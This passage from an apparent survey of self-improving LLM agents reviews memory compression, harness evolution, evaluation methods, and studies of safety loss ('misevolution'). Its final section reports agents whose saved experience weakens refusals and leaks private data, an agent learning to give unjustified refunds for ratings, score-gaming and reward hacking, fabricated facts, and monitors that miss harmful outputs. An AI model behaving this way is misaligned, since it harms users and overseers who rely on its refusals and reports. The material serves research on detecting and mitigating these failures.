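In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested this with 78 questions about facts that change during a series of conversations. For example, a person might mention living in one city and later moving to another, and the agent has to give the current city. In one condition, the model read all the conversations when it answered. In the other, it read them one at a time, rewrote its notes after each one in at most 300 characters, and then answered from the notes alone.

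| Model | Full history | Bounded notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly with the full history but incorrectly with its notes, and one question correctly with its notes but incorrectly with the full history. The failures with notes usually happened because the notes had lost the relevant fact or still contained an outdated version. The notes were severely limited, to 300 characters or about 50 words, but each question involved only about two conversations.

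Patel then tested whether more space would help with longer histories, using 25 of the questions and a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini. When the history grew from about two conversations to 48, accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit in proportion, to about 7,150 characters, left accuracy at 28%. Four questions changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong.

With only 25 questions, the test could have missed a gain or loss of up to about 20 points. It also did not measure how much of the extra space the model used. Still, the result fits the experiments on puzzles. The agent rewrote its notes 48 times in both conditions, and a higher limit does not prevent a rewrite from dropping or distorting a fact. A version that only appended dated facts would test this explanation.

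### Training a model to manage a small memory

Some developers train models to maintain a small memory. This training changes the weights, so it is not self-improvement in the sense used here, but a builder can choose a model trained this way. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model reads a long text in pieces of 5,000 tokens, rewrites a memory of 1,024 tokens after each piece, and earns a reward if its final answer is correct.

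The accuracy of the larger of their two models fell only from 80.5% to 71.1% as the text grew from 7,000 to 3.5 million tokens. At the longest length, the model rewrote its memory about 700 times, so frequent rewriting doesn't have to ruin a memory. But the model had the question while it read, so it could keep the relevant facts and drop the rest. Patel's agent had to take notes before it received the question.

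Similarly, the agent in *MEM1* (2025) updates one cumulative summary at every step. Later systems give the model more ways to recover or organize information. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) lets the model recall earlier memories. With a small model and no reinforcement learning, however, both this method and MemAgent deteriorated sharply on long texts. Mem-α, according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), trains a model to maintain several kinds of memory at once. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trains coding agents to keep a notes file of limited size with ordinary file commands. Patel also trained a small model, which raised its accuracy on the changing facts from 9.0% to 16.7%, or from 7 correct answers to 13, in a single run.

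### A short summary with a complete log

An agent can store its full history without reading all of it. GrepMem, presented in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026), summarizes the agent's work whenever the prompt approaches its limit, and the agent continues from the original task and the summary. The harness saves every message and tool result in a plain text file, which the agent can search for a word, number or pattern.

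The researchers compared GrepMem with a version that had only the summaries, using Qwen3.5-9B before and after training it to use each kind of memory.

| Task | Summary, before training | With log, before training | Summary, after training | With log, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up exact values | 10.9% | 93.9% | 13.9% | 97.4% |
| Find or count log entries | 6.6% | 75.0% | 6.6% | 95.3% |
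| Answer questions about an agent's past actions | 41.7% | 45.8% | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| Research three questions together | 45.2% | 40.9% | 38.1% | 46.9% |

The log helped greatly when questions required exact details that a summary had dropped. It helped little with questions about an agent's past actions, because many of these concerned causes or changes of state, which summaries usually preserved. On the research task, the untrained model did better with summaries alone. GrepMem led after training, partly because training had made the summary version worse.

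Searching adds few tokens when the log contains information that the agent needs. After training, GrepMem used 19% more tokens than summaries alone on the first two tasks. On the questions about past actions, it used 2.3 times as many and gained less than one point. The search also matches text rather than meaning, so the agent must guess words that appear in the log.

### What to keep, summarize and delete

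Storage is cheap compared with model calls, so most agents can keep complete records outside the prompt. These records are most useful when later tasks are unknown or may depend on an exact name, number or date. They also let a builder write new lessons with a better model, which is impossible once only the old lessons remain. But full records may contain private information, so they need access controls and a deletion date.

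If tasks are repetitive, a builder can put records directly into the prompt before trying to write lessons, and a small sample may be enough. In the WebShop tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 16 records gave an average reward of 51 out of 100, compared with 47 for the full set and 18 for no memory.

Summaries help when the question is already known, or when tasks vary so much that an old record rarely fits a new one. The model should write lessons from several related tasks together, once it has enough examples to see what they share. Each lesson should state when it applies and link to its source. A summary must also keep the words that a later search will need. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that compression can drop names, dates and identifiers while the memory still appears complete.

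Deletion is appropriate for duplicates, outdated facts and lessons that mislead the agent. When someone moves house, the agent's working notes should contain only the new address, while the log can keep the old one with its date. To check a doubtful lesson, the builder can run the same tasks with and without it, as in the WebShop experiment. The builder can use counts like ACE's to choose which lessons to test first, although these counts depend on the agent's own judgment of what helped.

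As with other edits, comparing the current memory with an older saved copy can reveal a slow decline. If the score has clearly fallen, the builder can restore an earlier copy and rewrite the later lessons from the records.

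## Measuring whether improvement lasts and where it comes from

Most studies of self-improvement compare the agent's performance before the first edit with its performance after the last one. That comparison cannot distinguish steady improvement from a sharp drop followed by a recovery, and it does not show whether the edits caused the gain.

### Five measures and an example

Suppose an agent edits its harness for ten rounds, and a tester reruns the same 50 tasks after each round.

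| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 20 | 23 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 9 | 12 | 21 | 25 | 27 |

The first and last scores show a rise from 40% to 54% but omit round 6, when an edit broke the harness and the agent solved only nine tasks. Suppose also that the final version fails 5 of the 20 tasks the original solved, and that two more complete runs end with 18 and 24 tasks solved. Finally, suppose that on 40 new tasks the original solves 16 and the final version solves 18.

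| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final gain | Last score minus first score | 54% − 40% = 14 points |
| Drop from peak to end | Best score minus last score | 68% − 54% = 14 points |
| Solved tasks later lost | Share of the tasks solved at the start that the final version fails | 5/20 = 25% |
| Spread across runs | Standard deviation of the final gain | Gains of 14, −4 and 8 points, so about 9 points |
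| Transfer | Gain on tasks that played no part in the self-improvement | 45% − 40% = 5 points |

Even these five measures don't show the collapse, because the agent had partly recovered by the end. A judge should also check the largest drop from any earlier peak, which is 50 points here.

Luck inflates some of these figures. An agent with a constant 60% chance of solving each of 50 tasks would, on average, score about 11 points lower on its last test than on the best of its 11 tests. The 14-point drop in the example is weak evidence of decline, but the 50-point drop is far too large to be luck. An unchanged agent will also fail some tasks it solved before when it tries them again. Running an unedited agent on the same schedule shows how much of both kinds of loss would occur without any edits.

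In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a system that edits an agent's prompts, tools and control code, on 80 training tasks. The original agent solved 34 tasks and the final one solved 43. But after the fourth of five passes through the tasks, the agent solved only six, because an edit had broken the code that assembles messages.

The final version solved 13 tasks that the original had failed, but failed 4 of the 34 (12%) that the original had solved. One of the study's formulas measures forgetting as the fall in the total score, with a minimum of zero, so it gives zero for this run despite the 4 lost tasks.

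The stopping point can also change which method looks best. When AHE read 20 tasks before each edit, its score on 55 new tasks rose from 40.0% to 49.1%. When it read 10 or 80, the score fell by about 15 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that 20 was the best balance between too little evidence and too much to analyse. But each setting ran only once, and the 20-task run would have ended in collapse if it had stopped one pass earlier. Another run, trained only on academic questions, had gained 7.3 points on new tasks by its third pass but ended at 0% on every test set. Saving every version would have allowed the third-pass version to be recovered.

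### Following one ability through later updates

A total score also mixes different abilities, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks one ability at a time. Its agents trade in a simulated market and may update a memory or skill after each of five practice sessions. After every update, the researchers freeze a copy and test it on separate sessions whose results the agent never sees. The score is the percentage return on starting wealth, minus penalties for breaking trading limits.

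They arrange the practice sessions in three ways:

- Accumulation: all five sessions involve the same kind of market, such as one with a persistent trend. This tests whether the agent learns something that works in new sessions.
- Interference: two sessions of one kind come before three of other kinds. This tests whether the agent keeps what it learned first.
- Reversal: three sessions follow one rule and two follow the opposite rule. This tests whether the agent revises a rule that no longer holds.

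An agent that never updates goes through the same sessions for comparison. The researchers also test each trained agent with its memory or skill switched off to see whether its performance depends on what it stored. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long sequences of related tasks, recommends such removal tests for the same reason.

The comparison covers nine methods of carrying experience forward, five of which write skills. Two of these five have a performance gate: SkillOpt's gate compares average validation scores, and SkillBoost's also limits how many cases may get worse. SkillX, Trace2Skill and SkillGrad check only that the new skill is valid and different from the old one. All figures in the table are relative to the agent that never updates, so a negative loss means the method lost less than that agent did.

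| Method | Performance gate | Gain, similar sessions | Gain, changed sessions | Average loss of earlier ability | Loss in worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | Yes | 0.76 | −0.27 | 0.53 | 5.20 |
| SkillBoost | Yes, with limits on regressions | 1.60 | 0.54 | −0.21 | −1.66 |
| SkillX | No | 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.66 | −5.11 |
| Trace2Skill | No | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.48 | −3.14 |
| SkillGrad | No | 0.56 | −0.38 | −0.22 | −2.11 |

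SkillOpt had the second-best overall gain of the nine methods, but its skills hurt performance when sessions presented market information differently or brought in different opponents. It also had the largest losses of earlier ability. Its performance declined in 20.8% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the agent that never updates, but the average decline was 5.6 points rather than 3.1. Switching its skill off made almost no difference in new sessions. An agent without its skill should perform like one that never learned, so part of SkillOpt's apparent gain is probably noise.

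A large improvement can also reflect a poor starting point. After the rule reversed, the biggest improvement came from a memory that writes a rule after a single session. It gained 0.72 points over two updates, but it started 0.63 points below the agent that never updates and ended 0.09 above it. With a correction for multiple comparisons, no method's improvement after a reversal was statistically significant.

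The table cannot show whether gates help, because the methods differ in many other ways. A separate experiment added a gate to one updating method. With the gate, the share of accepted updates that helped in unseen sessions rose from 9.3% to 29.5%, and the rate of harmful acceptances fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the method also missed more good updates. Its validation results agreed with the unseen sessions only about 56% of the time, with or without the gate, so the gate helped mainly by accepting fewer updates.

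A strict limit on regressions can also block a necessary change. In one case where a rule was reversed, SkillBoost's gate rejected a candidate that raised the score on the new task by 12.1 points and lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.9. The candidate broke the limit because it did worse on one earlier task, even though that task followed the old rule.

The rankings can depend on the order of practice. When Lin, Liu and colleagues reversed the order of five practice sessions, SkillOpt's gain went from 5.6 points to −3.9 and SkillBoost's from −0.2 to 5.9. They also ran one finished SkillBoost skill 50 times on a single changed session, and it did worse than no skill in 48 of those runs. Measuring how much the learning varies requires repeating the whole self-improvement process, because rerunning a finished agent only measures random variation at test time.

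Unrestricted editing can also weaken old abilities while adding new ones in areas other than trading. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), workflows that evolved freely on complex tasks became more elaborate and handled those tasks better, but got worse at simple tasks that the original workflow could do.

### Edits or extra attempts?

A search for a better harness runs the agent many times and often uses test results. The extra attempts and feedback could raise the score even if none of the edits helped. Wang and colleagues examined this by comparing harness evolution with repeated attempts on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They gave every method a budget of five attempts per task, first without the tasks' tests and then with them. The table gives averages over three models.

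| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved on all the tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness edited separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, the model itself picked the best of its five independent attempts, and the other methods used their last version. Evolving one harness for all the tasks gave no benefit on average, and with GPT-5.4 the score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, the agent solved the most tasks when it kept the harness fixed and revised its solution. Differences of one or two percentage points mean little, since GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% and 56.9% with the same starting harness in the two comparisons.

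The researchers also tested whether an evolved harness transfers to new tasks. They evolved it on 45 tasks, selected a version using 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average stayed at 63.2%. This is good evidence against a large gain, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of a few points.

The edits themselves clearly helped on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Each method had 2,000 actions per game, and the score reflects both progress and efficiency compared with a human. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average was 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when the agent could edit only its memory, and 77.5 when it could also edit its skills, tools and other parts of the harness. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the corresponding scores were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2. The agents wrote tools for comparing frames and marking routes, and could reuse them for the rest of the game. More freedom to edit helped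 here, probably because the starting harness lacked tools that the games required and the agent received frequent feedback.

Editing the harness also helped on EdgeBench's long game simulations, where the agents started from Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Over 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.8's average best score was 54.7 with harness edits and 48.3 without them, and GPT-5.4's was 49.8 with edits and 45.9 without.

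### Gains that carry over

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) found that a freely edited harness could help on new tasks. The same model solved tasks and rewrote its own harness, starting from 49 lines of code. Each of the five rounds used 60 new tasks from five test sets. A new version had to run correctly and stay within a limit on added lines, which fell from 500 to 100, but it did not have to score better. Xu added the limit because early runs without one filled the harness with rules that suited only individual tasks.

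On unseen tasks from the same five test sets, GPT-5.6 Sol scored an average of 5.0 points higher with its evolved harnesses than with the original. Three complete runs ended within a point of one another. GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points in its one run. Both models did about as well with their own harnesses as with the ones engineers had built. On five other test sets, GPT-5.6 Sol gained an average of 12.5 points, but most of the gain came from one set of web research questions, and the other four scores barely changed.

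Among the five test sets used to evolve the harnesses, the gains were largest on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Wang and colleagues had found no transfer. Both studies started with little more than a command shell, but Xu used newer models, mixed five kinds of task and never reused a training task. Any of these differences could explain the different results. In the *SEAGym* experiments, AHE, the system Wang and colleagues had tested, gained on new tasks in one setting but lost heavily in others. These results don't support a general claim about whether evolved harnesses transfer.

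A gain on new tasks may still come from using more computation on each task. For example, Xu's evolved harnesses included independent reviews of finished work, which require extra model calls. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides a gain into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder, which is an upper limit on the improvement that could generalize. Overfitting or extra computation explained a large share of the gain in many of the settings tested.

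*Self-Harness* reported gains in all nine of its own combinations of model and test set, but in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), it and a similar system, Meta-Harness, scored below the starting harness in half of 24 combinations, by about ten points at worst. Neither system had used the scored tasks to select edits, whereas the original study did use its hidden tasks that way. Self-Harness also used the most test runs of any method without getting the best results. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, so an independent repeat would be useful.

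Longer searches sometimes help. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the harnesses that Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 produced kept scoring higher as the budget grew from 24 to 48 hours. To tell whether this is a good use of the extra day, one would have to compare it with a day of additional attempts.

### Which models benefit?

Self-improvement requires both writing useful updates and using them. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these abilities by using different models in the two roles. Each agent worked through a sequence of tasks, and each attempt was scored before the other model could learn from it.

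The choice of model for writing updates mattered little. The researchers had each of seven models write updates, then averaged the gains of three agents that used them. The average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any test set. On SkillsBench, updates from Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, produced an average gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for updates from Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, both models wrote essentially the same procedure, including a filtering step that the agent had previously missed.

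Which model used the updates mattered much more. Each gain in the table is the best result from three writers, so it is somewhat optimistic. The last two columns give the share of SkillsBench attempts in which the agent loaded a skill, and how often it followed a skill it had loaded, according to a model judge.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified, start | Gain | SkillsBench, start | Gain | Loaded a skill | Followed it |
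|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 0.0% | 5.8 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.7% | 1.1 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 0.0% | 7.0 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 5.8% | 15.1 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 24.4% | 3.5 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 25.6% | 5.8 | 96% | 76% |

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, while the much weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the much stronger Opus gained 2.6. But the pattern depends on the task. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-235B gained the least and Haiku gained the most.

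Lin, Wu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less because they already solve most of the tasks. That explanation fits SWE-bench Verified but not SkillsBench, where Opus failed about three-quarters of the tasks at the start and still gained only 5.8 points. A written procedure may not be able to fix its remaining failures.

Weak models often fail to use the skills they are given. Qwen3-32B sometimes put its request for a skill inside a larger command, so the harness did not load it. When the skill did load, the model gradually stopped following it. A judge scored its adherence at 0.52 just after loading and 0.13 at the end of the task, compared with 0.89 and 0.80 for Opus. If an agent gains little from new skills, its builder should check the records to see whether the agent loads and follows them before trying a better skill writer.

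These results suggest using the stronger model for the tasks and the cheaper one for writing updates, but the updates in this study were mostly short skills. SkillOpt lost a substantial part of its gain when a smaller model wrote the edits. Rewriting a whole harness may be harder still. In Xu's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash gained only 1.9 points, and GPT-5.6 Luna, another smaller model, ended below its starting score. Each model wrote and used its own harness, so it is unclear whether the difficulty was in writing the harness or using it.

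An evolved harness may also suit only the model it evolved with. When Zheng and colleagues swapped AHE's harnesses between models, the harness evolved with GPT-5.4 raised that model's score on new tasks by 5.5 points but lowered GLM's by 7.3. These differences amount to three and four tasks, so their exact size is uncertain, but they are a reason to retest a harness after changing the model.

### When an agent meets each task once

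In many real tasks, an agent cannot make five attempts with a fixed harness, because it cannot undo an action such as sending an email or paying an invoice. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Yusen Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, studies agents that attempt each task only once and have to learn from the sequence of tasks.

The thesis builds on ACE, in which the agent's list of lessons grows but the optimizer that writes them does not learn from its own experience. Hu tested two versions in which the optimizer kept its own record across tasks, one of which had a head start from offline retries. Neither reliably beat a comparable version of ACE on AppWorld. With a smaller model, the optimizer with its own record produced a much longer list of lessons and the agent did worse, possibly because nothing pruned the list.

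ACE's lessons helped on AppWorld, where tasks are related and use the same apps. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied test of tool use, agents with ACE did not consistently beat agents that learned nothing. To find out why, Hu built an automated audit that compared the agents' records with the benchmark's internal files, and ran it on 74 tasks that agents often failed. The audit reported a problem with the benchmark in all 74 and a well-supported fault in the agent in only 35. In the other 39, a critic that assumes the agent made a mistake may write a lesson about a fault that doesn't exist.

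Hu chose these tasks because agents failed them often, so the results do not estimate how much of Toolathlon is faulty. Running the same audit on tasks that agents usually solve would show how readily the audit reports benchmark problems. Even so, the audit is a reason to read a sample of failures before letting an agent learn from them.

Improvement is also harder to judge when tasks never repeat, because a rising score may only reflect easier tasks later in the sequence. The most direct check is to run a copy of the agent with learning disabled on the same sequence, in a simulation if the actions have real consequences.

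### A checklist for claimed gains

1. Look for the score after every round, including the lowest, and not just the first and last.
2. Count the tasks that the final version lost, and compare that with how many an unedited agent loses when it tries the same tasks again.
3. Check how many times the researchers repeated the whole search, and whether the gain is larger than the spread.
4. Make sure that the test tasks played no part in writing edits, choosing a version or deciding when to stop.
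5. Compare the result with the starting harness given the same attempts, feedback and computation.
6. See whether the gain disappears when the new memory, skill or code is removed.
7. Check whether the model and starting harness resemble the ones you plan to use.
8. Read some of the failures to confirm that the tests marked them correctly.

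## Checking whether self-improvement makes an agent less safe

Suppose a personal-assistant agent prepares its user for a medical appointment by combining a calendar entry, an email and an insurance record. This works well, so the agent saves a rule to include every related record in future. When the user's employer later asks which days the user is free, the agent follows the rule and sends medical details along with the dates. The agent has become better at gathering information but worse at keeping it private, although nobody attacked it or intended this.

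Measures that count solved tasks can miss this kind of change. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, trace it to the way many memory systems decide what to keep:

M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {(q, s) : r_task > δ}.

The memory M stores a record of task q and strategy s whenever the task score r_task exceeds a threshold δ. This rule doesn't take safety or honesty into account, so an unsafe shortcut that scores above δ is stored just as a sound method would be. Cheng and colleagues ran agents on harmless tasks in mathematics, science, coding and tool use, with accurate feedback on every answer. As the agents gained experience, their task performance generally rose and their trustworthiness declined overall, though the pattern varied by subject.

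Losing safety is different from losing ability. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* studies the loss of ability, such as when an agent that moves from geometry to number theory overwrites its geometry skills. In the EvoFSM paper, Zhang and colleagues blur this distinction by citing a study of safety failures as evidence that free rewriting causes instability and failed evolution. Their own experiments measure only task performance, so they provide no evidence that a state machine keeps an agent safer.

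### The first study of misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) coined the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results. The paper examines four routes: retraining the model, accumulating memory, creating or importing tools, and changing the workflow. Safety declined after retraining, but the other three routes leave the model's weights fixed.

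In a test of memory, a coding agent called SE-Agent wrote down strategies during three rounds of ordinary bug fixing on SWE-bench Verified. It was then asked to write harmful code. Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of requests and successfully produced harmful code for 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and succeeded on 20.6%.

They also tested whether agents would repeat a bad habit that had once worked. In each of 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the agent's memory contained records of actions that had earned good feedback, and the agent then received a request for which the same action would be wrong. Seven models acted unsafely in an average of 71.8% of cases, and in none without the memory. The researchers wrote the records by hand to mislead the agents, so the figure measures how easily agents can be misled, not how often this happens in practice.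 In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, however, the agent developed such a habit on its own. It gave an unjustified refund, received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings.

The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could save a tool during a harmless task and reuse it in a later one where security mattered. Across eight models, the later task went wrong in 56% to 76% of cases. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) later objected in *SEABench* that the study does not establish which failures came from self-improvement. An agent that wrote new code for the later task might have made the same mistakes.

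For workflows, Shao and colleagues used AFlow to optimize a coding agent for 20 rounds on short programming exercises. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful responses rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow only generated three answers and combined them, which seemed harmless, but the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most harmful. AFlow's mild limits on edits did not prevent this loss of safety. The result comes from one model and one optimized workflow.

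### Why harmless experience weakens refusals

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why self-improvement can make agents less safe. Their agents collected memories only from harmless web and household tasks, then received harmful requests. With a fixed memory, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three test sets.

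The researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length to test whether longer prompts were responsible. The table gives the share of harmful web-browsing requests that succeeded, this time with a memory that grew as the agent worked.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
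| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories was therefore the main cause. Most described how to carry out a task, and they contained little about when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made the agent less safe, even though each was harmless on its own. Safety did not recover in longer runs of up to about 800 steps.

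However, part of the rise occurs because the agent becomes more capable. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On the household tests, 18% to 39% of these changes happened mainly because the memory taught the agent the correct output format. In these cases, the agent had been safe only because it could not complete the task. Testers should count refusals separately from failed attempts, because an agent that tries to cause harm and fails may succeed after its next improvement.

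### When an agent learns from harmful tasks

Deployed agents will also receive some harmful requests, and may save what they learn from them. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated nine harmful tasks with nine related harmless ones, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the agent's saved skills carried over from one task to the next.

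They compared five update methods on four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), all running MiniMax-M2.7. The table averages the results over the four agents.

| Update method | What it learns from | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.2% |
| EvoSkill | Failed tasks | 77.6% |
| SkillClaw | All tasks | 51.0% |
| AutoSkill | All tasks | 60.9% |
| SkillsVote | Successful tasks | 57.8% |
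| SkillOpt | Scored tasks, with a gate on each edit | 58.3% |

A sixth method, built into Hermes and tested only there, raised the rate from 43.6% to 72.4%. Of the 21 combinations of agent and method, 17 completed more harmful tasks than the same agent without updates, and 15 completed more harmless ones. Choosing a method only for its usefulness would often mean that the agent also completes more harmful tasks.

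The results depend on the experiment's scoring, which counted a harmful task as a success if the agent achieved the harmful goal. EvoSkill learns from failures, so it treated a refusal as a failure to fix, which probably explains why it had the highest rate. With SkillOpt, an edit that makes the agent better at a harmful task raises the score, so the edit can pass the gate and become permanent. The gate would then reject a later edit that restored the refusal, because the score would fall.

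Mao and colleagues chose this definition of success to expose the problem. A working system would have the same flaw if it rewarded the agent for doing whatever the user asked. SkillOpt's rate of harmful completions rose on three agents but fell on Codex, and the main judge found no harm in its new sessions.

Agents using other methods did cause harm in the new sessions. For example, an agent might save a setup procedure that copies private files to an outside server, then repeat it for a user who wants only the standard setup. All 21 combinations saved some unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. EvoSkill caused harm in 25% to 31% of the new tasks, depending on the agent.

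When the researchers replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in new sessions fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is consistent with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, who tested their agents on harmful requests. Harmless experience can make an agent more likely to carry out a harmful request, even if the agent rarely causes harm during ordinary work.

### Useful rules in the wrong place

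Das and colleagues found that an agent can also act unsafely on ordinary tasks after learning from harmless experience, at least in cases chosen to reveal the problem. They built a simulated personal assistant with linked records of a fictional user's email, health, finances and travel. Each of 48 task sequences had five tasks for learning and five for testing safety. During the learning tasks, the agent could edit only one part of its harness: its instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. The researchers then switched learning off and compared the agent with a copy that had never learned. They used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

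Learning raised task completion in the test stage from 35.7% to 47.2%. It also raised the rate of safety failures from 0% to 43.9%, but the researchers had searched for tests that the original agent passed and the changed agent failed, so neither safety figure estimates the rate in normal use. A fairer comparison includes all 3,435 attempts with each agent during the search, in which the original agent failed 24% and the changed agent failed 32%. Both agents faced the same tests, though these were still unusually difficult.

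Failures were most common when agents could edit their tools and skills (55.8%), followed by instructions (38.8%) and memory (37.1%). One agent had removed private details by default, but then wrote a tool that removed them only on request. New instructions often contained words such as "always" and took priority over the safety rules at the top of the prompt. The safest part to edit depended on the model. When agents could edit only their memory procedures, Kimi failed 70.0% of its tests and Grok failed 18.8%, the highest and lowest rates for any combination of model and editable part.

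The agents also became less honest. The changed agents failed 45% of the time on tests of whether they would invent missing facts. In a sample of Kimi's written reasoning, the share that kept an unsupported claim rose from 43.3% to 69.6%.

### What each limit protects

Freezing a safety rule's wording doesn't preserve its effect. Acharya and colleagues found that a frozen rule became less effective as the text around it changed. Stated values have the same problem, since a prompt can keep the word "honesty" through a hundred rewrites while the agent's answers change.

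Limiting the size of edits makes them easier to review, but even a short edit can make an agent much less safe. In *ManagerBench* (2025), adding one instruction to achieve the goal and treat nothing else as important lowered a Gemini model's score for avoiding harm by 55 points. The instruction affected GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 less. A self-improving agent could easily write a milder version of it after failing to finish several tasks.

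A performance gate protects only the properties its score measures, and sometimes it fails to protect even those. In one experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, an agent raised its score without fixing the fault the score was supposed to detect.

The memory rule above does not require trustworthiness to stay above some minimum, but a separate safety test adds that requirement. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) provides some evidence that such a test can catch harmful edits. The paper's test checked proposed edits against a set of protected behaviours, and most of the edits it rejected had fixed the immediate problem but harmed one of those behaviours. The set was small and some runs received weaker checks, so the test may have missed other regressions.

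A useful safety test needs three kinds of task:

- Harmful requests, to measure refusals and successful harm.
- Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to detect excessive refusal.
- Ordinary tasks in a new session with the agent's saved memory, skills and tools, to detect harm that nobody requested.

As with performance, the tester should compare each new version with the original agent as well as the previous one. The tester also needs enough tests, since an agent that passes 100 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of about 3% on similar tasks. Shah and Kathrotia also recommend retesting archived versions when safety policies change, since an old version may not meet the new rules.

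Human approval has less experimental support. *HarnessX* lets a person approve risky edits, but its experiments did not use this feature. Reviewers may spot problems more easily in prompts than in skills. According to *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), prompts that led models to game a score generally described the strategy openly, and researchers could remove it while keeping the performance gains. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, however, a model judge rated the apparent legitimacy of AutoSkill's unsafe skills at about 4 out of 5, meaning that probably only a security specialist would notice the danger.

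Approval is simpler when it concerns what an agent may do. Shah and Kathrotia advise never letting a new version give itself wider access than the previous version had. Restoring an older version does not undo a sent email or a payment, so *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends separate authorization and spending limits for actions with serious consequences.

### How well mitigations work, and what they cost

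Simple instructions help only partly. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's combining step lowered successful harmful responses only from 83.1% to 77.5%. The largest improvement came when agents considered importing outside code with hidden malicious parts. Telling them to assess the code's safety first raised one model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%.

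Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals in an agent's memory largely prevented the rise in harmful behaviour, even when the memory also contained records of completed harmful tasks. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

Das and colleagues trained a monitor to look for unresolved risks in Kimi's reasoning before Kimi acted. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools and skills. A faulty tool can cause harm while the agent's reasoning looks normal. The method also requires access to the full reasoning, which some providers hide.

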